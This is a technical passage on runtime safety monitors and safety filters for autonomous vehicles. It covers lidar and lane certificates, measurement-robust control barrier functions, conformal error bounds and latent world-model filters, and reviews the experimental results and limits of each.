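The permitted gap determines which obstacles the proof covers. In *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper from 2020, Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that range, the certificate can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The gap grows in proportion to distance, so at the 27 m that mattered in Tempe it would be about 25 cm, much narrower than a bicycle seen from the side. A certificate with this setting was about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor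 checked it in tens of milliseconds. A finer setting would need more points and more time.

The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car with a real lidar unit. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller left the confetti out of the certificate, and the monitor let the car continue because the remaining points were dense enough. They then hung plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly removed them as snow. This left a gap in the points, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The tests covered both kinds of error, but *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing* (Wang, 2020) claims success only in simple scenarios.

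### Would it have prevented the Uber crash?

Guajardo and colleagues extended the certificate to moving objects. The controller now groups the lidar points into objects and gives a velocity for each. The monitor checks that the points of an object lie close together and move at compatible velocities, that every part of the view ahead contains a point, and that points labelled as ground are at ground level. It also checks that every object is further away than the car's stopping distance, given the speeds of both the car and the object.

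Guajardo and colleagues tried the monitor in the CARLA simulator in four scenarios, including one in which a bicycle crosses the road as in Tempe. The monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. However, the controller had grouped the points correctly in this run, so it tested the distance check but not the checks for faulty perception. They do not report whether the car would have stopped in time.

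The simpler lidar certificate would have avoided the classification problem in Tempe, but it covers only the car's own lane at the present moment and does not predict who is about to enter it. The woman reached the lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 27 m away. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m. A monitor that rejected the certificate at once and braked fully could therefore have stopped the car with about a quarter of a second to spare. If she had stepped into the lane 15 m ahead of the car, the certificate would have remained valid until the car was too close to stop.

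### The lane-marking certificate

A camera image is weaker evidence than a lidar point, because a pixel alone does not give distance. The lane-marking certificate contains the signed image, two curves for the lane's edges, and the settings needed to compare them with the image. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and about as far apart as the regulations require, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US motorway. It then picks out edges and bright areas in the image and checks that they line up with the curves. It uses only classical image processing, with no neural network.

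Jackson and colleagues ran this monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several cases where openpilot had misplaced the lane, though openpilot corrected each error by itself within a few seconds. They give no rates for missed errors or false alarms, and the test was open-loop. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they acknowledge is too slow for a real car. On the model car, they used extra strips of tape to trick a simple lane detector, and the monitor rejected the false lanes every time.

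A camera can mistake something that is not on the road for a lane line. Jackson and colleagues describe a Tesla that almost hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. They therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that each line lies on the ground. To test this, they raised one of two strips of tape on a platform so that the pair still looked like a lane to the camera, and the monitor rejected the lane. But the monitor does not check the controller's estimate of where the ground is, which is unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

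### What the certificates leave open

The lidar certificate does not depend on an object's class, so the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. It can also miss a tall, thin pole, because the proof covers only obstacles that exceed both the permitted width and the permitted height. The lidar unit on the model car scanned in only sixteen rows, so a horizontal bar such as a car-park barrier could lie undetected between two of them. The extended version also fails to detect when the controller splits one object into several.

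Unnecessary stops are a more practical problem. The monitor brakes whenever the controller fails to produce a valid certificate, even if the road is clear. In the recorded drives, faded paint and queues of cars that hid the lane lines caused such failures. With lidar, a surface seen at a shallow angle can produce points so far apart that the monitor treats one object as two and rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is harder to defend where stopping is dangerous. They suggest accumulating evidence over several frames so that the car does not stop when a lane line briefly disappears.

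The design also requires a controller that produces evidence to justify its decisions. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces none, which is one reason commercial systems put other kinds of checks around learned driving models.

Finally, the monitor depends on trustworthy sensors. In a software test with camera images, Jackson and colleagues wrote four malicious controllers, which proposed false lanes, altered the image or its timestamp, sent old images or sent nothing. The monitor caught all four, but it accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old, which would add almost 16 m to the stopping distance at the speed of the Uber test car. The lidar tests on the model car did not use signatures, although timing experiments suggest that they would add little delay. The fastest method signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

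A signature proves that a reading came from the sensor unaltered, but not that the reading is correct. The extended certificate also accepts beams that return no reflection, recording them as points at infinite distance. A dark or mirror-like surface that reflects too little light back could therefore be mistaken for open road. Guajardo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not yet allow for sensor noise or missing points, and that doing so would require a numerical bound on the error.

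## Allowing for perception error in the safe set

When perception error has a known numerical bound, each reported distance becomes a range, and the filter must choose a command that is safe for every distance in that range. This shrinks the set of admissible actions. For the stopped obstacle, the filter must use the shortest distance. At 15 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the control barrier function (CBF) with γ = 1 required braking at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If the reported 30 m may be wrong by up to 2 m, the obstacle could be only 28 m away. The spare distance then falls from 11.25 m to 9.25 m, and the minimum braking rises to 6 × (1 − 9.25/15) = 2.3 m/s².

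An error in speed adds to this. If the car may be travelling 0.5 m/s faster than its sensors indicate, the worst case is 28 m at 15.5 m/s. The filter then allows only braking between 2.9 and 6 m/s², compared with 1.5 to 6 m/s² if the measurements were exact.

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish errors about an object's state, its class and its existence. A margin in metres accounts only for state errors, such as a wrong position.

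### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

The worst case is easy to find for the stopped obstacle, because a shorter distance and a higher speed are always worse. If the vehicle also steers, the worst state may depend on the command. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin to the CBF condition to avoid searching for the worst state.

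The rate at which h changes has a part that does not depend on the command, L_f h, and a part proportional to the command u, L_g h·u. If x̂ is the estimated state, the measurement-robust condition is

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

ε is the largest possible difference between the estimated and true states, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, γh and L_g h, which are the maximum rates at which these quantities can change from one state to another. Multiplying each constant by ε gives the largest error that state estimation can cause in the corresponding quantity. A command that satisfies this inequality at the estimated state therefore satisfies the ordinary CBF condition at the true state. The function h is a measurement-robust CBF if such a command exists for every estimate the car can obtain while it is in the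 safe set. When ε = 0, the inequality reduces to the ordinary CBF condition.

The K₃ term makes the margin grow with the command, because uncertainty about the state also makes the effect of steering or braking uncertain. The filter's optimisation problem remains convex and standard software solves it quickly, although it is no longer a quadratic program.

Designers thus have to bound the estimation error and the three rates of change. If only the distance is uncertain, K₁ and K₃ are zero and K₂ is 1, and the condition again gives 2.3 m/s² for the stopped obstacle. If the speed is also uncertain and the safe set includes speeds up to 20 m/s, K₁ is 1, K₂ is about 3.5, K₃ is about 0.17 and the combined error ε is about 2.06. The required braking is then just over 6 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, compared with 2.9 m/s² from the direct calculation. The margin is valid but larger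 than necessary, because it applies the steepest slope, found at 20 m/s, to a car travelling at 15 m/s.

Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues then tested it on a real one in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). They combined it with a fallback manoeuvre that the filter simulates one second ahead, because a Segway must tilt backwards before it can slow down. The Segway drove forward at up to 1 m/s and had to stay within 2 m of a reference point. A stereo camera with motion sensors estimated its position. The researchers compared these estimates with motion-capture measurements and set ε to 0.4 m.

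With the standard filter, the Segway's estimated position stayed within the limit, but its actual position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. The filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

This demonstrates the principle clearly, but it is an easy case for perception. The limit was a fixed coordinate, so the camera only had to track the Segway's own movement, not detect an obstacle. The researchers also estimated some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found. The proof would not hold if there were a steeper slope between the samples.

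### When the class is uncertain

A margin in metres cannot represent uncertainty about whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. *PURSS*, a proposal by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues from the University of Waterloo and Intel, extends RSS to such cases. The perception system reports a set of possible scenes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The car may take only actions that RSS allows in every scene in the set.

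Each perceived value becomes an interval. In the paper's example, the perception system estimates the speed of the car ahead at 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The interval is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. If the following car also travels at 30 m/s, the RSS formula with the braking values used earlier gives a minimum distance of 79 m when the estimate is treated as exact. Using the lower end of the interval instead raises the minimum distance to 83 m at 68% confidence and 86 m at 95%.

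An object whose class is uncertain is given a broader class that covers the alternatives. Suppose a car approaches a side street at 8 m/s and could turn right or drive on. In poor light, perception detects a figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. It is on a path beside the road, 15 m beyond the side street and 1.5 m from the line the car would follow if it drove on. Assume a pedestrian can move at 2 m/s in any direction, and a cyclist at 7 m/s along the path but only 1 m/s sideways. The car can brake at 6 m/s² and needs 3 seconds to turn across the path.

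| Action | If the figure is a pedestrian | If it is a cyclist | If it may be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right across the path | Allowed: the pedestrian covers at most 6 m | Forbidden: the cyclist may cover 21 m | Forbidden |
| Drive on past the figure at 8 m/s | Forbidden: the limit is 4.5 m/s | Allowed: the limit is 9 m/s | Forbidden |
| Slow to 4.5 m/s and drive on | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

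The speed limits follow from the time the figure needs to reach the car's path, as for the pedestrian behind the parked van. Neither classification is the cautious choice for both manoeuvres, so a designer cannot simply program the software to treat the figure as the more vulnerable road user.

PURSS still depends on the motion predicted for each class. In the Tempe crash, even a filter that kept all of the Uber software's predictions at once would have found no conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact.

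The confidence required of perception is another difficulty. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki sets different levels for different questions. The car's judgment of whether something blocks the lane, and of its distance to within 5 cm, may be wrong with a probability of at most one in a billion. Its judgment of whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a fixed object may be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the car may leave that question open 10% of the time, since it can stop for either. Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that nobody could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw machine learning's use in reducing risk further ahead.

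Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, apply the risk threshold to the RSS distance rather than to each measurement. They limit the probability that the distance the car uses is shorter than the one it would need if it knew the scene exactly. This probability is closer to what a regulator would want to know than the confidence in each measurement.

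### Where the bounds come from

The simplest way to estimate perception error is to run the perception software on held-out data, which are labelled recordings that engineers kept out of training, and measure its errors. But even after a thousand images, the next one could produce a larger error than any they measured.

Conformal prediction uses the recorded errors to set a bound that the next error will stay within with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Engineers sort the n recorded errors by size and take the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the new case must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

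High confidence requires a lot of data. The formula requires at least 9,999 recorded errors for a failure probability of one in 10,000, and about a billion for Czarnecki's probability of one in a billion.

At ten images a second, an error bound with 95% coverage fails every two seconds on average, and the failures tend to come in runs. The coverage is also an average over conditions. If nine tenths of the data come from daytime, a bound that holds for 99% of daytime images and only 59% of night-time images still has 95% coverage overall.

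Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, work in the opposite direction. They calculate how much error the car can tolerate and then measure how often perception stays within that tolerance. The researchers, from Sayan Mitra's group, applied this to a lane-keeping system in which a neural network called LaneNet finds the lane in camera images. The method has four steps:

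1. Divide the car's possible states into a grid. In each part, fit a simple linear formula that gives the average perception output for a given true position and heading.
2. Analyse the steering program to find which perception outputs would make the car unsafe.
3. Around the average output, draw the largest set that contains none of these unsafe outputs. The sets together form a simplified model of perception, and a program-checking tool confirms that the car stays safe with it.
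4. Run the real network on simulated images and count how often its output falls inside the set. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

In some parts of the grid, the precision was above 90%, with a statistical confidence of at least 90%. Surprisingly, it was low in some of the safest states, where the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The proof covers the car with the simplified model, and the link between that model and LaneNet is only statistical. Hsieh and colleagues say that proving this link is well beyond current verification methods. Engineers can still use the approach to find the states in which perception needs to improve.

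### Planning a route that the camera can see

If the bound on perception error depends on where the car is, a planner can avoid places where perception is poor. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bound in its controller. A pre-trained image network and a small learned layer reduce each camera image to a few numbers. The researchers compare these numbers with the values expected for the true state and fit a smooth function of the state that lies above the errors. The planner optimises the route and the steering corrections together, so that every state the car could reach within the error bound satisfies the constraints.

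In the main driving test, a simulated car crossed a car park under an overhead camera while an almost opaque patch hid the middle of the image. The planner took a route around the hidden area. Leeman and colleagues ran each method 750 times, from 15 starting positions. In the table, a success is a run that reached the goal without a collision.

| Method | Successful runs | Runs that violated a constraint |
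|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 98.5% | 1.6% |
| Plan as if the estimates were exact | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Seek good visibility but add no margin | 48.1% | 55.9% |

The third method shows that seeking good visibility does not remove the need for a margin. VISION-SLS would have had no violations if all the assumptions had held, so at least one assumption failed in about 12 runs. The fitted error bound is a plausible cause. In a check on 500 random states, the bound covered the true error in 91.4% of cases with 50 calibration points and in 99% with 500. Using 1,500 points did not improve coverage further.

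On a simulated model racing car with lidar, VISION-SLS was safe in all runs, compared with the 93% reported for an earlier method based on conformal prediction. On a real wheeled robot with an onboard camera, all three runs through an office stayed within the predicted limits, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. Computing the plan in the car park took 3.6 seconds for 4.5 seconds of driving, and a car in traffic could not wait that long for a new plan. It would also lack the overhead camera used in the car park.

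### Correcting perception during the drive

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the controller as it is and modify its input. A second neural network takes the perception output and generates a set of possible true states that could have produced it. The software picks the riskiest of these, such as the one closest to the car ahead or to the lane edge, and passes it to the controller. The car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others.

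The researchers trained this second network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. They then tested it in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned perception, it did so only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, all with rain and fog, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

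The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios safe (73%) and caused no failures in the other nine. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true state had at some point been outside the predicted set. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, but a drive consists of many such cases, and a few misses can be enough to cause a crash.

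The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. With the same perception software and the same correction, one of the three controllers was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, while another was safe in only six. The 73% therefore applies to the combinations tested and is a poor guide to how well the correction would work in another car.

### Missed objects and unfamiliar conditions

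A distance bound does not help with an object that perception fails to detect, because there is no reported distance to subtract 2 m from. Hoss and colleagues note that the safety standard UL 4600 calls for the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections. Engineers can measure the miss rate, but a rate of, say, 1% does not translate into a margin in metres.

The theory of Dean and colleagues does not cover undetected objects, because it assumes that each measurement determines the complete state. Under that assumption, better software could in principle recover the state. But an image of a lorry does not show whether a pedestrian is standing behind it. A car can protect itself against undetected objects by requiring evidence that the road is empty, as the lidar certificate does, or by assuming that someone may be in any area it cannot see.

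A bound can also fail when conditions change. Suppose engineers measured errors of up to 2 m in dry daylight, but at night the software overestimates distances by 4 m. The filter subtracts only 2 m, so the car still aims to stop 2 m beyond the near side of the obstacle. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is most reliable near the data used to calibrate it. They recommend recalibrating it for each new environment, which is practical for a robot that moves to another office but not for a car that drives into a fog bank. The car would have to detect that conditions had changed, and in 2019 Czarnecki described such detection as far from useful in practice.

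### The cost of margins

Making every error bound very wide would slow the car or stop it altogether. Allowing for sideways errors restricts the car most. The car in the lane-keeping test had only 0.85 m to spare on each side when it was in the middle of its lane. An error bound of 0.4 m, as on the Segway, uses up almost half of that, and a bound of 0.85 m leaves no position in the lane that the filter would accept. Salay and colleagues name this loss of progress as the main drawback of their method and leave the trade-off to future work.

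*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, measured how much of the margin is unnecessary. Christian Pek, who developed the online verification method, supervised it. Van Dolderen simulated a 1 m wide square robot that had to pass through narrow gaps and a cluttered room. The baseline was a measurement-robust CBF with one worst-case error bound and one set of Lipschitz constants for the whole area. With this baseline, the robot got stuck in both environments, even though a safe path existed.

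Van Dolderen made the error bound depend on how well the sensors covered the robot's current location. The filter now took its Lipschitz constants only from places the robot could reach within two time steps. Van Dolderen also had the software ignore the steepest slopes and lower the speed limit if the robot stopped making progress near an obstacle.

The study measured conservatism as the free space the filter demanded beyond the robot's own diagonal, averaged over three runs.

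| Filter | Narrow gaps | Cluttered room | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worst-case margin everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
| Local error bound only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| All three changes | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

The full method reduced the extra space by 65.2% in the first environment and 68.5% in the second, without a collision. However, the safety proof holds only while the filter accounts for every slope. In a further run through the gaps with the same settings, the filter worked on average at about the 93rd percentile of the slopes, so the proof often did not apply. The proof still holds with the local error bound, which provides most of the reduction, but the robot still got stuck when that was the only change.

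The conditions were also easier than those on a road. The robot could move in any direction at once, the obstacles stood still, and the software had the correct noise level for its position estimate at each location. When van Dolderen raised the highest noise level from 0.10 m to 0.15 m, the robot with all three changes got stuck as well.

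## Safety filters that work on camera images

Some driving networks turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration without producing a list of objects, so a safety filter has no distance to put into h = d − v²/(2b). A colour image of 960 by 600 pixels contains about 1.7 million numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them mean that the car can still stop. Engineers can keep the formula for h and train the driving network to estimate the quantities in it, or drop the formula and learn h from images labelled safe or unsafe.

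### A safety layer inside the driving network

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, kept the formula. They made the optimisation of a CBF filter the last layer of a neural network that drives from a single front camera. For this layer, the network must estimate

- the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, d,
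- its heading relative to the lane,
- the distance along the road to the obstacle, Δs,
- the obstacle's own offset from the lane centre, d_obs.

It also estimates the car's speed and steering angle. Their rates of change give the acceleration and steering rate that the network would apply without the safety layer.

The layer covers the obstacle with a disc of radius r and uses

h = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r².

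Acceleration and steering rate affect only the second derivative of h, so the layer needs a high-order CBF. In its simplest form the condition is

d²h/dt² + (p₁ + p₂)·dh/dt + p₁p₂h ≥ 0.

The layer is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in its inputs would change the corrected command. Training can then use errors in the final command to adjust everything before the layer, including p₁ and p₂, which the network sets anew for each image. These values determine how early the correction starts, so the network can leave more room in some scenes than in others. In theory any positive values keep the car safe, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar image could leave the optimisation without a solution.

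The network was trained on about 400,000 images to imitate a controller that was given all exact positions. The images came from about two hours of real driving and from VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from recorded drives. The network was then tested in closed loop in VISTA, with another vehicle in the car's path.

| Network | Episodes with a crash | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
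| Without the safety layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the safety layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the safety layer and true positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, but the car still crashed in 28% of episodes, far from the "safety guaranteed" driving that the paper describes. Replacing the estimated positions with true ones removed about nine tenths of the remaining crashes, so perception errors caused most of them. The paper attributes the crashes in the last 3% of episodes to differences between the vehicle model and the simulated car, and to movement between control cycles.

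Errors in d_obs, the obstacle's lateral offset from the lane centre, were the most harmful. If the obstacle is 1 m to the left of the lane centre and the network places it 1 m to the right, the layer steers left, towards the obstacle, which can make a collision more likely than it would be without a filter.

The researchers also drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered rural test site. For safety, they mostly inserted virtual cars into the camera image and ran only a few tests with a real parked car. In one example, the network avoided the car ahead only when it had the layer. In sharp turns, the car was more likely to leave the road without the lane-keeping constraints. These results are individual trajectories, not crash rates, and the experiments covered one obstacle at a time. In one run, the car returned to the road only slowly, with the steering at its limit, because its tyres slipped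 in the snow, and the vehicle model does not include slipping.

### Learning the barrier itself

A differentiable layer still requires a formula for h and a model of the car. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, dispensed with both. Their latent safety filter works on features, the list of numbers into which a neural network compresses an image. Building and running it takes five steps:

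1. An encoder turns the current images into features z.
2. A world model, trained on recorded images and commands, predicts the features z′ that would follow each command.
3. A classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, is negative if the features show a failure that has already happened.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces a value V that is also negative where failure has become unavoidable.
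5. In operation, the filter predicts z′ for the nominal command. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, it passes the command. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over.

The value should satisfy

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where a is the command that leads to z′. This is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with features in place of positions and speeds. The features are far too numerous for a grid (544 numbers in one experiment), so a neural network approximates V.

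Nakamura and colleagues checked the approximation on a toy car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid one round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The image-based safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where avoiding one was possible, and a policy that knew the car's true position did so from 246. This is a good result, but the camera looked straight down on a single obstacle that never moved. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

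### Which vision models worked best

Training an encoder takes many images, and recordings of accidents are scarce. In *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, Yang and Sibai (2024) therefore used four existing vision models and kept them frozen while training the filter. Their data came from DeepAccident, a set of crashes and near-normal drives simulated in CARLA and filmed by six cameras on each car. They tested the filter offline, on recorded states and commands, so the paper has no collision or intervention rates.

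VC-1, a model trained partly on robot and navigation images, gave the best results overall. With one method that learns a CBF, it recognised 45% of unsafe commands and accepted 92% of safe ones. With another, it recognised 54% and accepted 87%. A third method learns the dividing line between safe and unsafe commands directly. With VC-1, it recognised 92% of unsafe commands but accepted only 27% of safe ones, so a car with this filter would hardly be able to drive.

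With both CBF methods, VC-1 separated safe from unsafe commands better than a filter that received the true positions and speeds of all vehicles. Yang and Sibai suggest that images contain useful extra information, such as the way other vehicles are facing. The difference may also have more to do with how poorly both filters learned. In the learned CBF condition, the term containing the command was so small that the result depended almost entirely on the state. Such a filter can warn of danger but can't determine whether braking would help. The term is probably small because the recordings show only one command for each scene, so the network never learns what a different command would have done.

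Yang and Sibai also labelled some inevitable collision states as safe in their training data, a problem they partly acknowledge. They labelled the states in the last half second before a crash as safe and only the commands as unsafe. In that half second, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s is at most 7.5 m away but needs 18.75 m to stop.

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the filters take control. They tested five kinds of image features in three simulated tasks, with 50 episodes for each filter. The table covers the two driving tasks. In one, a toy car is seen from above, and in the other, a small vehicle with a forward camera crosses an arena of hazards. A violation is a time step spent in a failure state, such as a collision. Fine-tuning means that training the filter also adjusted the vision model.

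| Vision model | Toy car: violations per episode | Toy car: reached goal | Arena: violations per episode | Arena: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.2 | 98% | 61.1 | 100% |
| VC-1, frozen | 8.9 | 98% | 53.5 | 38% |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 7.3 | 98% | 19.4 | 24% |
| R3M, frozen | 8.4 | 98% | 73.4 | 86% |
| DINO-CLS, frozen | 5.0 | 98% | 48.6 | 44% |
| DINO-CLS, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 98% | 30.7 | 26% |
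| Trained from scratch | 6.0 | 98% | 36.0 | 28% |

DINO-CLS, a compact image summary from the vision model DINOv2, was the most consistent choice once fine-tuned. VC-1 had looked best offline, but with its features frozen, the toy car did slightly worse than with no filter. Offline accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter works on the car. Tabbara and colleagues similarly found that some features that were good for recognising failures produced poor filters.

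In the arena, fine-tuned DINO-CLS halved the violations but reduced the share of episodes in which the vehicle reached its goal from 100% to 26%. The researchers did not report how often the filters intervened. They used CARLA only to test whether a classifier could recognise collisions, so none of these closed-loop results come from simulated road traffic.

### What happens to the guarantee

In a latent filter, the encoder, the world model, the failure classifier and the value V are all learned, so there is no known formula or measured distance on which to base a proof. Even a perfect solution for V would prove safety only in the world as the model represents it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances because each learned part can introduce errors.

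In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated one such error. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a toy car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Three existing methods, including two designed to adapt to uncertainty, intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter compares the features the model predicted with those the encoder computes from the next image. As the difference grows, the filter considers all features within a larger radius of the prediction and uses the lowest V among them. It intervened earlier, and the car avoided the obstacle.

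This remedy depends on the error showing up in the features, but Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) proved in *Latent Safety Filters* that some errors do not. One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole on a short track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but discards the cart's position. In two runs with identical features and commands, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds. Predictions of the features showed no sign of either failure. No monitor that uses only the features and commands can detect this kind of error.

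They also calculated what a guarantee would require. Let φ be the learned barrier and h the true one. D is the largest amount by which h can fall between a reference state and another state with the same features. The world model's predicted rate of change is wrong by at most e, L is the steepest slope of φ, and γ is the CBF constant. If φ never exceeds h in the reference states and the filter enforces the CBF condition on φ, then

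h ≥ −(L·e/γ + D).

The designer has to add both terms to the barrier as a margin to keep h above zero. Suppose an encoder correctly encodes the distance to a stopped obstacle but produces the same features at 15 and 16 m/s. The stopping distances are 18.75 m and 21.3 m, so D is about 2.6 m if 15 m/s is the reference. If the encoder misses the obstacle entirely, an empty road and a blocked one produce the same features, and any margin large enough to be safe would prevent the car from driving at all.

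Calculating D requires the true state and the true h, but a latent filter is meant to work without them. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) has a similar requirement because features count as safe only if no unsafe state produces them. Nobody can check every state for a road seen through a camera.

An encoder can drop an obstacle that is plainly visible to the camera, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) showed by simulating a ball in a maze with a block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. The world model's encoder had been trained to predict its own next features, which it could do without representing the block. The safety filter built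 on that encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, distinguished 86% of the pairs.

The researchers used conformal prediction to set each filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average.

| Encoder | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Episodes with an intervention | Goals reached |
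|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model only | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 79% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 81% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 57% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The maze walls caused most of the hazards, so good performance on those hid the failure. The statistical guarantee covers the random pushes in the recorded data, not the actions that a planner chooses. The separate encoder was clearly the best design here, since the ball reached as many goals as without a filter and hit the block in 1% of episodes instead of 11%. It is unknown whether this carries over to traffic. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that driving models that combine vision and language can register an obstacle without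 braking for it.

### Hazards that cannot be written as distances

The main argument for learned barriers is that some failures have no usable formula. Nakamura and colleagues tested a filter on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets spill depends on the grip, the speed and the way the bag folds, and the camera cannot see inside the bag. But people can easily label images that show sweets on the table. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out.

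This is convincing evidence that a filter can learn such a hazard from images, where a distance formula would not have helped. But the filter had seen only one kind of bag. It still worked when the researchers changed the bag's colour, but failed with two stiffer kinds of bag. A camera may also not show the hazard at all. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) compares a filter that has only a normal camera with one that also has infrared images, in a task where a vehicle has to leave a hot area before it overheats.

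The argument is much weaker for ordinary driving. The driving experiments described here concern collisions and road edges, for which formulas exist. The largest improvement came from giving Xiao and colleagues' formula accurate positions. A learned barrier could still be useful for hazards such as a badly secured load on the lorry ahead. On present evidence, it should only tighten the limits set by measured distances, because its features may miss an obstacle.

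## A vision-language model that sets the safety limits

A camera can also supply the numbers in a known distance formula. Stopping distance depends on grip, which a car can measure only once its wheels are on the surface. A driver who sees snow ahead slows down before reaching it, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, enable a simulated car to do the same. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, describes the driving conditions. Its description sets the limits within which an ordinary controller may steer, brake and accelerate.

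If the friction coefficient between tyres and road is μ, a car can decelerate at no more than μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². From speed v, it therefore needs at least v²/(2μg) of road to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is about 25 m on a dry road with μ = 0.8 and 102 m on snow with μ = 0.2.

### From an image to two numbers

Every two seconds, the VLM receives an image from the front camera and a fixed prompt. It must choose one label in each of four fields:

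- road surface: dry, wet or snow
- weather: clear, heavy rain or dense fog
- time of day: day or night
- artificial lighting: none, partial or strong

The prompt describes what each label looks like and settles some unclear cases, such as a wet road without falling rain, which counts as clear weather. The software then checks that the answer contains only permitted labels. Yang and colleagues ask for labels because they consider VLMs more reliable at choosing categories than at estimating quantities.

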